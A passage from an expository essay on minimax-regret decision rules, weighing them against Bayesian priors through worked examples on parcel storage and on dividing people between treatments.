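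In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski disputes the common practice of filling the gap by saying that the simpler explanation is more probable. He quotes the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who holds that simplicity is itself evidence of truth. He also quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who advised choosing among equally successful hypotheses partly by simplicity but admitted that the choice must be somewhat arbitrary. Manski knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He adds that people who give such advice rarely consider whether choosing one hypothesis leads to good decisions, when a decision maker could instead keep all of them in view. Simplicity may still be a good reason to prefer an algorithm that is easier to run, whether or not simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

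The Bayesian has a good reply to part of this, which is that minimax regret still uses a prior but derives it from the payoffs. Without the option of asking, the rule for the parcels corresponds to a probability of 1/3 that colour matters. If wrongly using the floor led to a loss of 40 instead of 0.8, that probability would fall to about 1 per cent. It would be unreasonable to change a belief in this way, because the evidence is the same. A defender of minimax regret can accept this, because the rule was never meant to express a belief, but then cannot claim that the rule reflects what is likely.

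The objection is strongest when the manager has real evidence about the odds, perhaps from other warehouses. The evidence need not be precise. If it shows only that q is at least 0.4, the shelf is best for every remaining value. If it shows that q is at most 0.1, always using the floor has an expected regret of at most 0.08. But if the remaining range includes 0.4, where the decision is hardest, the worst expected regret is still 0.24, because every action has an expected regret of at least 0.24 at that value.

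Without such evidence, the case for minimax regret is much stronger. A planner can explain the decision to people with different priors by citing a limit on the loss that holds whichever of them is right. A Bayesian decision with an arbitrary prior gives either no such limit or a much larger one.

### Options that nobody chooses

Another drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even if nobody uses the new option. The statistician Herman Chernoff criticised this in 1954.

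Suppose at first that there is no room on the floor, so the system can only use the shelf or ask.

| | Regret if colour matters | Regret if weight matters | Minimax-regret probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf, no floor available | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ask, no floor available | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shelf, floor available | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ask, floor available | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Clearing some floor space lowers the probability that the system uses the shelf from 0.6 to 0.2, even though it never uses the floor. A deterministic system switches from always using the shelf to always asking. A Bayesian would never do this, because if the shelf has a higher expected welfare than asking, it still does after someone clears the floor.

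The reply to this objection is that the new option changes how much a mistake loses. If weight matters and the floor is available, a parcel on the shelf could have been worth 0.8 instead of 0.6. That difference matters to someone who must compensate the couriers for everything a better decision would have achieved. It doesn't matter to a planner who cares only about what happens to the parcels, so for that planner the objection succeeds. In either case, the list of options needs as much justification as the list of worlds, because adding actions that nobody could take can change the recommendation.

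### Dividing people between treatments

Even a planner who accepts the mathematics may be unable to carry out a divided policy. Running two treatments takes extra work, and people with the same needs get different ones, which many would consider unfair. Montiel Olea and colleagues propose their least-randomising rule partly for these reasons. They put minimax regret first and consider the inconvenience of randomising only when choosing among the rules that achieve it.

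A planner who cares more about avoiding a split between actions can accept a larger regret. When the interval is known, choosing by its midpoint at most doubles the regret. When the estimate is noisy, the extra regret from an all-or-nothing rule depends on the precision of the trial. In the earlier table, it was 5 per cent when the standard error was 3 and 42 per cent when the standard error was 1.

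Kitagawa and colleagues give a reason to divide the population more often. Expected regret does not reflect how much a rule's regret varies from sample to sample, so they average the square of the regret, which penalises large losses more heavily. The best rule then always divides the population, even if the trial and target populations are identical. If they are identical and the estimate is one standard error above zero, the planner treats 92 per cent of people, whereas under ordinary minimax regret the planner would treat everyone. As the possible difference between the populations grows, the share treated moves towards half.

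Dividing people at random is also a randomised trial in the target population, a benefit that none of these calculations include. If the outcomes arrive before the next group needs treatment, the planner can learn whether the effect is positive and stop dividing people.

### Which worlds to admit

All of these rules depend on a limit the planner must choose, such as k or C. The table shows how this choice affects the decision for the trial with a known effect of 2.

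| Largest possible difference, k | Possible effects in the target population | Share to treat | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | −2 to 6 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 6 | −4 to 8 | 67% | 2.67 |
| 20 | −18 to 22 | 55% | 9.9 |

The trial data provide no information about k, so the planner's judgement about it plays much the same role as a Bayesian's prior. That judgement also imposes a strangely abrupt cutoff. With k = 6, an effect of −4 counts in full but one of −4.01 does not count at all. A Bayesian could fairly object that the planner has replaced one untestable assumption with another.

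A planner cannot solve the problem by allowing for every conceivable world. Tetenov (2017), in *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, cites a result by Stoye about patients who differ in some continuous measurement, such as blood pressure. If the effect of a treatment can vary with that measurement in any way, minimax regret does not fall as the sample grows. No new patient has exactly the same measurement as an earlier one, so earlier patients' outcomes need not apply to the new patient. The result changes if the planner limits how the effect can vary with the measurement, or considers only a restricted set of treatment rules.

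An interval has some advantages over a full prior. People who disagree about the probability of every value may still agree on the extremes, and earlier trials can show how far effects have differed between populations. A planner can also repeat the calculation with several limits. In Yata's study, the recommendation was the same throughout the plausible range, so people who disagreed about the exact limit had no reason to disagree about the schools. In the example above, a planner whose advisers support values of k between 0 and 2 can treat everyone without choosing a single value. If the advisers support values up to 20, the share to treat depends on whose limit the planner adopts, and more data from the same trial will not resolve the disagreement.
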